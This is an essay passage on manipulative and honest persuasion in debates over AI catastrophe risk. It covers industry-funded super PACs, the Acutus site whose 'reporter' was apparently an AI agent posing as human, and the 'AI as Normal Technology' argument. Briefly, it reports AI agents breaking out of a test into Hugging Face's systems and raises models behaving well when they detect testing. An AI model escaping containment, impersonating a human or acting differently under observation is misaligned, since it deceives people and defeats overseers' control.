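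Calm can fit the facts as badly as fear does, because a calm person treats a danger as too small to worry about. A viewer who isn't sure whether to trust Evan Hubinger or Yann LeCun might reasonably put the risk of AI catastrophe at 2 percent over ten years. An advert that left her with no worry at all would then have misled her, although if LeCun is right, her calm very nearly fits the facts.

### Ridicule and false certainty

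The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" that "'AI risk' has developed into a cult". In January 2026 Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained of a "science fiction narrative". Political groups backed by the industry call people who warn of AI catastrophe "doomers".

None of these labels is a reason to think AI is safe. Atomic bombs were science fiction when H. G. Wells wrote about them in 1914, and they were later built. But a woman who expects her friends to call her a doomer may keep her worries to herself, and on the pressure account, using the label is manipulation if the speaker is counting on her embarrassment. "Cult" at least suggests some evidence, that believers copy one another instead of thinking. However, Severin Field's survey found that experts who expect AI to stay controllable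 also tend to share a common set of beliefs.

Some ridicule contains an argument. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too remote to work on yet, and listeners can check whether that still holds. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2015, because AI agents have already broken out of a test and into another company's computers.

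Andreessen also writes that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". This is an argument, though a poor one, because the case for catastrophe requires only a system that pursues a goal well. A chess program isn't alive, but it defends its king. His certainty is harder to excuse than this mistake, since promising that nothing can go wrong requires being sure that every argument for danger fails, and even LeCun's estimate isn't zero. If Andreessen believes what he wrote, he manipulated nobody by Noggle's standard, though he may have by Jason Hanna's if the danger is real.

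### Cures, China and motives

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", also from 2023, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The first claim could be a strong reason against a pause. About 60 million people die each year. If faster progress in AI would prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Among the roughly 8 billion people alive now, a year's pause would then prevent more deaths than it caused only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

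Nora thinks a pause would reduce the risk by much more than that, while Victor may think it would achieve nothing. The calculation also assumes that a pause would delay medical research, although PauseAI wants to halt only the most advanced systems. An honest speaker could invite people to argue about these figures. The word "murder" doesn't help them do that, and it makes anyone who hesitates feel guilty. Campaigners who call AI executives murderers do the same thing.

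Andreessen also writes that the "single greatest risk" is that China achieves global dominance in AI. Rivalry with China is a real reason for America not to stop alone. It is a weaker objection to a treaty that binds both countries, and it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers, whoever they were. A speaker who brings up China so that people will forget to ask about control is tricking them by drawing their attention away from what matters.

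Finally, Andreessen says that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". Some are paid to study the danger, but he is paid by investors who profit if AI spreads quickly. Anyone who dismisses the experts for being paid has to dismiss him too. The same problem weakens the charge that warnings are a sales pitch.

### Leading the Future and its allies

The best-funded opponents of strict AI regulation work through Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2025). By November 2026 the total had reached $125 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The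 super PAC had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to Think Big, which courts Democrats, and American Mission, which courts Republicans.

Think Big's advert for a Democrat in Utah praised him because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement. American Mission's advert for a Republican in Texas called him a "MAGA warrior". Neither advert mentioned AI.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Leading the Future and a rival network that favours tighter regulation spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent millions opposing him and later endorsed the act. The group might have sincerely changed its mind, but if the earlier adverts didn't mention AI policy, voters who saw them could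 hardly have guessed that it was the reason for the attacks.

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on adverts by the following spring. The heads of Leading the Future promised to expose "misinformation being spread by ideological groups". The nonprofit paid social media creators to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The newsletter Obsolete reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz discovered this when somebody offered her money to take part.

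On 16 November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported a larger operation. It followed tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers on X and concluded that a marketing company called Urban Legend had probably paid them to promote articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship, but one did and named Build American AI.

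The links are good evidence that somebody paid, but weaker evidence of who did, because Urban Legend has many clients. Several of the campaigns also attacked OpenAI for being "woke", and it would be odd for Brockman's allies to fund that.

Groups that warn of AI catastrophe pay video creators too, as ControlAI did with SciShow. Viewers need to know about the payment, whichever side made it.

### The Acutus affair

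In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen", who wanted to interview him for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The article already had a title, and Chen offered only written questions. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. On 24 April the group published Johnston's investigation, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, which concludes that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent.

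Acutus, which told readers that its work was "independent reporting", had published 94 articles in less than four months. An AI detector classed 69 percent of them as entirely machine-written and another 28 percent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's own code is stronger evidence of AI use. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions that "the AI interviewer" should ask. The final review of an article typically took 44 seconds.

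About 15 percent of the articles concerned AI. One criticised John Sherman, whom the Center for AI Safety had briefly employed, for suggesting on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the danger. Sherman's remark deserved criticism. But Acutus also reported that it had asked his video company's clients whether they would keep working with him, which puts pressure on a critic's income instead of answering him. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that Chen wrote to the group in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

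The evidence linking Acutus to the AI industry involves two other firms. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus, had written or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's head, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future. But Novus has other clients, and Acutus also ran articles that favoured drug companies and the cryptocurrency lobby. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore reasonably describes the evidence against OpenAI as circumstantial.

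Leading the Future replied, in a statement that Obsolete quotes, that it had not known about Acutus before the investigation, that an outside vendor appeared to have used the site "without our knowledge", and that it had dismissed the vendor. This reply strengthens the connection, because it means somebody working for the super PAC probably did use Acutus, but nobody has shown that its leaders knew.

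On 1 June, OpenAI answered more generally in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It says that the company has never given money to a super PAC, that Brockman supports Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that advocacy groups should not engage in "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* then reported that the director of Build American AI had named OpenAI in a text message as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI was a funder. The director may have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

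Within days of OpenAI's statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors had run anonymous accounts on X. One of the accounts Lorenz and Johnston had exposed was called "Doomers are dumb". The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, says in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that the network's posts mocked critics with pictures of people with Down syndrome.

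Another account, "John Doomer", pretended to belong to an extreme opponent of AI. Two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home, it posted a picture of an assault rifle. Such impersonation is worse than ridicule because it fabricates evidence about what the critics are like. Someone who believed the post was real could reasonably have concluded that people who fear AI are dangerous.

Acutus probably persuaded hardly anyone. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) notes that the site had almost no traffic and published nothing new after the story broke. The fake reporter was still deceptive. One reader of Johnston's article asked him to say who funds his own work, which is a fair question for anyone who investigates other people's funding.

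### Honest reassurance

Much reassurance is not manipulative. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is almost certainly harmless, explains why, and says which changes he should come back for is trying to make him as calm as the evidence allows. Hank Green did something similar on a smaller scale when he shared his doubts about extinction and added that he was "a very optimistic person", so his readers could allow for his temperament.

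The best-known reasoned case for less alarm is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much and as gradually as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to be slow to trust AI for similar reasons, and they cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use.

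They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A company can limit a system's permissions, monitor its actions and shut it down when it misbehaves, without making sure that its goals are perfect. They think a system would have to do well on small tasks before anyone let it make important decisions. They treat a takeover by a misaligned AI as speculative, but take misuse, accidents and inequality seriously. Since they might be wrong, they favour measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better defences against attack, over a ban that could concentrate the technology in a few hands.

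This is rational persuasion. Readers can see each step and know what would count against it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, answered in 2025 with "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". It argued, among other things, that doctors and lawyers already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve them. A stronger reply is that a dangerous system might never need customers. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, however slowly hospitals adopt AI. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important job.

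Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the break-in was a security failure that people noticed and can guard against by ordinary means. That is a good answer for systems that are worse than their supervisors at finding holes in the defences, but it is less convincing for systems that are better at it, or that behave well on small tasks because they can tell they are being tested. So recent events have weakened the argument from slow adoption more than the argument that people can keep control, and nobody can settle the latter until more capable systems exist.

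### Manufactured doubt about tobacco and climate

Critics of the AI industry often compare its reassurances to those of cigarette companies, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In December 1953 the heads of America's largest tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm to respond to evidence that smoking causes cancer. They only needed to persuade smokers that scientists hadn't made up their minds, not to prove that cigarettes were safe. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product".

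Some of the same people later cast doubt on climate science. The physicist Frederick Seitz helped a tobacco company distribute research money and then co-founded an institute that disputed global warming. By then, the disagreement he described hardly existed among climate scientists. In 2004, Oreskes examined 928 scientific abstracts on climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans were causing it.

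The comparison with the tobacco industry fits Acutus fairly well, because that industry also paid for messages that seemed to come from independent sources. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor badly, because experts do disagree about AI catastrophe, while cigarette companies were misleading people when they said that experts disagreed about smoking. Tobacco executives also hid what their own scientists knew, whereas the heads of several AI companies have said in public that their technology could cause extinction. Calling every sceptic a merchant of doubt is therefore another attack on motives.

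A sceptic can still misuse honest doubt by arguing that because experts disagree, there is no need to act. That was a bad argument about cigarettes even when the evidence was new, because not knowing whether something is safe can be a reason to avoid it, as it is with a bridge that might not hold.

### Swap the conclusion, keep the tactic

Imagining the same tactic used to support the opposite conclusion can help people notice when they are judging a message by which side it is on. If their verdict changes, a difference in the evidence should explain why. If there is no such difference, they were probably objecting to the conclusion rather than the tactic.

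Both sides have run similar election adverts. Leading the Future's main rival, Public First Action, wants stricter safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic, though Sledge reports that Anthropic forbids spending its donations on elections. Koltai found that committees funded by Public First Action also ran adverts that supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience, and the examples she gives don't mention AI either. A campaigner who thinks Leading the Future manipulated voters by hiding its interest in AI has to say the same of Public First Action. Both probably were manipulative on Klenk's negligence account, because the sponsors seem to have picked whichever reasons would win the seat.

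A campaigner who warns of AI catastrophe might say that her side hides its purpose only because billions of lives are at stake. But someone who expects AI to cure cancer can offer the same excuse, and neither would accept it from the other. Leading the Future has more money than its rival, which makes its adverts more influential but no less honest.

A second pair starts with the invented advert in which a girl sleeps while a voice says, "The people building AI say it could kill her." In the reversed version, a girl lies in a hospital bed while a voice says, "AI could find her cure. Some people want to pause it." Both adverts use a child to make viewers care, and neither gives any odds. Someone who thinks the first is fair but incomplete should start by thinking the same of the second.

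A critic may then be able to judge between the two by checking the evidence, rather than by which frightened parent she sympathises with. The first line reports a statement that company heads really signed. The second implies that a pause would delay this girl's cure, so its makers would need to show that the research depends on the systems a pause would stop. If they can't, their advert is more misleading, but if they can, it may be the better of the two, because it would give viewers a specific harm from a pause to weigh.

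The rule can't catch people who are consistently too lenient. A consultant who has written scare adverts for both parties will pass it easily, because he will see nothing wrong with either version.
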